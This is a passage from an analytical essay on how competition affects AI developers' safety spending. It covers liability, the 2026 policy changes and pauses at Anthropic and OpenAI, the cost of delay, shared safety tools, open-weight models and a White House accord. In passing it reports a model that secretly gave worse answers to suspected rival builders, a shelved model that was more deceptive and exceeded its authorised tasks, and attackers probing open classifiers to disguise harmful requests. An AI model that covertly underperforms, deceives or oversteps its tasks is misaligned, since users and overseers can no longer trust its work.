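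Better models may reduce the cost further. In the self-assessment Zhang and colleagues describe, Claude also names the kind of harm, gives a priority score for human review and explains its verdict in one sentence. The model that held the conversation also assesses it, so assessments improve with each new model. Developers have not found a comparable way to shorten testing.

Competition pushes companies to cut safety spending only if they gain from doing so. Liability can remove that gain by making a company pay for the harm it causes, but only if victims can show who caused it and the company can afford to pay. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only its $50 million, so its expected loss is $500,000 a year. A safeguard that costs $2 million a year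 and halves the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm annually but save the company only $250,000. Large developers have more to lose, so liability gives them a stronger incentive to spend on safety, although the damage from a catastrophe could exceed even their assets.

The last premise is that buyers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, argues that they can see some kinds of safety but not others. Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude without restrictions and lost a $200 million contract. Newspapers covered the dispute as a story about trust, and between February and late May the company's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in 2024 and to 1.7 in 2025, but investors apparently took no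 notice.

The valuation is weak evidence that customers reward safety, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing very fast. The distinction is still useful for safeguards. Customers notice false alarms but not missed attacks, so they push developers much harder to reduce false positives than to raise recall. A developer can please them by reducing false positives even if that lowers recall.

Disclosure can partly correct this. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, its 319-page safety document mentioned that the model would secretly give worse answers to anyone it judged to be using it to build a rival's frontier system. Researchers found the passage within hours and objected, which they could do only because Anthropic had disclosed the restriction. About a day later, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible.

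### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, said that its safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic also reserved the right to change this if other developers did not make similar commitments. On 24 February 2026, it removed the pause commitment. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic replaced the commitment with non-binding goals, regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and recommendations for the whole industry. By July, Anthropic had issued four further versions of the policy, which it still calls voluntary (Anthropic, 2026).

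Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy also states that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would lead. GovAI, a research organisation, largely accepted this reasoning and pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. But it warned that companies that had copied the original policy might now copy the change. Here a company is using the race argument to explain its own decision. This supports the claim that competition weakens promises to stop, but not that it weakens daily screening, which Anthropic was making cheaper and more accurate over the same period.

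In August, by contrast, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Forlini reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face breach and evidence that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity abilities, and said it wanted time to strengthen its monitoring and test environments. It had also committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause once a model reached the Critical level.

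The company decided not to charge customers for the extra monitoring. A spokesperson said the cost came from internal research, according to The Next Web. In August the monitoring did not yet cover any public use of Astra, so the decision was less generous than it sounds. But the monitoring still added to the company's spending, and the company does not expect a profit before 2030.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it had no need to slow down, citing a 186-page risk report and arguing that pausing its most capable models was unnecessary as long as the safeguards described in the report held. The two companies' decisions do not necessarily conflict, since OpenAI had just had a serious breach and Anthropic was describing different models. But they show the weakness of leaving the decision to each developer, because each judged its own safeguards by its own standard. Axios' *OpenAI's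 Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about danger, while another found the company's warnings credible.

OpenAI slowed down twice more in the autumn. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters (September 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised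 to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI's decisions, including shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, show that competition does not make caution impossible. They fit a milder version of the argument, in which a developer can be as cautious as its lead allows. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI and others, and that Astra was impressive. A company in OpenAI's position can lose a few weeks without losing its customers. It is less clear what OpenAI would do if it were behind. A model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so shelving Astra may have hurt OpenAI's business less than releasing it would have.

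The August pause followed a public breach, while Anthropic's change in February followed no visible failure. Competition may damage safety most when there are no visible failures, because the benefit of caution is then hard to see. Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort was genuine, but that market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment would determine how long it lasted.

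### Delay may cost more than compute

OpenAI said securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". When it announced the pause, a significant number of Astra's training and test runs still had to be moved to safer environments. The company did not give a figure for the cost, but rough arithmetic shows why delay can matter more than a compute bill.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, or about 6 per cent every two weeks, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. If a pause delayed all of this growth by two weeks, the company would lose about $930 million of revenue in a quarter like the third. If serving customers takes half of revenue, the lost profit would be $470 million. Screening at 1 per cent overhead costs $84 million over the same quarter, less than a fifth as much. At 20 per cent overhead, it would cost $1.68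 billion, more than the delay.

This is close to an upper limit, because a company can keep selling its existing models while it pauses one part of training. A pause can also leave expensive chips idle. Cape Fear Advisors note that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, so two weeks of it costs about $580 million whether or not Anthropic uses it. But a developer would use most of the chips for other work, such as serving customers or running safety tests.

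Safety overhead can also be expressed as time. If the compute needed to serve a given model halves every year, a developer with 20 per cent overhead has the costs that a rival without safeguards had about three months earlier. With 1 per cent overhead, the lag is five days. At that level, a two-week wait for tests is a larger competitive handicap than a year of screening.

A developer has some choice over what it gives up for safety. In Gan's model, it can take compute for safety research from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but does not delay new abilities. Taking it from capability research delays those abilities, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Which option sacrifices less depends on how much customers would gain from getting better models sooner.

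With Gan's standard assumptions, taking compute from customers early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the risk is lower to begin with. Both cuts roughly halve the underlying hazard. Slowing capability research as well improves the result by no more than one percentage point, even under the best rule. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured. If they are even roughly right, a developer afraid of falling behind could still do much more for safety by giving its customers a little less compute.

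Customers might leave if a rival offered them more, which may be why Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down together. By Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators in on its own, but will pace its development only if others do. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that becoming a public company will make a pause harder, because a late model would mean reporting a missed forecast on a quarterly earnings call. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects most of Anthropic's board and could resist such pressure. According to Mowshowitz, though, the founders and employees together can overrule it.

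### Small developers and shared tools

Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue at small companies. If the hypothetical service earns $10 per thousand exchanges, its $50 million fixed cost is 14 per cent of revenue at 100 million exchanges a day and about 0.1 per cent at 10 billion. A service with 10 million exchanges a day would take in only $36.5 million a year, less than the fixed cost alone, so it would have to cover fewer harms, accept weaker tests or buy its safeguards from someone else.

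Shared tools reduce this disadvantage. ROOST, a non-profit that began in February 2025 with support from Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, provides free, open-source safety software. Its tools include Coop, which organises cases for human review, and Osprey, which lets staff write rules that act on suspicious behaviour. ROOST also runs a community for developers who use open safety models such as gpt-oss-safeguard. A small company can start with these instead of building its own review system and training its own classifier.

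If shared tools halved the fixed cost, the service with 100 million exchanges a day would gain almost seven percentage points of margin, while the one with 10 billion would gain less than a tenth of a point. Large companies therefore give up little of their advantage over one another by sharing. They may also benefit from sharing, since attackers can use a weakly protected service against everyone.

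A small developer that uses free safety software still has to do most of the recurring work. It has to write its own policy, test the tools on its own traffic, choose thresholds, pay for compute and find people to review flagged content. Companies that use the same classifier also miss the same harmful content. An attacker can download an open classifier, privately test thousands of ways to disguise a harmful request without risking a ban, and then use the successful ones on every service that relies on that classifier. Each company would benefit from adding some private examples or a second check.

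### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. The developers still pay for safety training and tests before release. After that, the cost of screening passes to whoever runs the model, who may decide not to pay it. They can also remove the model's refusals with further training.

A company that hosts an open model for the public can protect it well, because it has access to the activations and can use a probe. But splitting the work among many hosts can raise its total cost. If 100 hosts each handled 10 million exchanges a day and each spent $5 million on its own policies, probes and tests, they would spend $500 million in total. One developer with the same total traffic and the $50 million fixed cost would spend a tenth as much. The developer of an open model could prevent much of this duplication by publishing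 a tested probe along with the parameters.

When an attacker runs a model privately, nobody screens its use, bans accounts or reviews flags, so the cost shifts to the people who have to defend themselves. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argues on OpenAI's behalf that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than frontier capability. If so, the direct danger is smaller for now, but hosts who compete on cost have the strongest reason to leave out screening. Lehane also expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available. If they do, a developer's spending on screening can delay misuse of a new ability but can't prevent it permanently.

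### What the White House Accord could equalise

One way to ease competitive pressure on safety budgets is to make every competitor bear the same cost. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

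For companies of this size, a safety team and an auditor are a small fixed cost, so equalising that cost changes little by itself. Auditors could do more by measuring each company's recall, false positives and monitoring coverage in the same way and publishing the results. Customers and insurers, who can't see these figures now, could then compare developers, and a company that saved money by accepting more missed attacks would risk losing business.

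The companies will have to hire their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum standards. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a safety team would not reveal whether the team's classifiers work, and one who depends on the company for fees may be reluctant to criticise it. OpenAI has endorsed a Californian bill, AB 1405, that would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

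A voluntary accord also does not bind companies that have not signed it. Lehane wants Congress to set mandatory rules for the few laboratories that develop the most capable systems, and to exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. The exemption would spare smaller companies large fixed costs that they could not afford. The proposal also serves OpenAI's interests, because its closest rivals would have to follow the same rules. The exemption would have to depend on what a model can do rather than on the size of the company, because a small developer with a very capable model could cause as much harm as a large one.

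Delay is the hardest burden to equalise between companies. A company can employ safety teams and auditors without having to wait, but a developer that shelves a model loses time to rivals that release theirs. Lehane calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Under such a standard, a company that failed a test could pause knowing its rivals would have to do the same if they failed it. OpenAI and Anthropic judged their own safeguards in August, and one paused while the other carried on. A common test could still have led to different decisions, but outsiders could have seen why.
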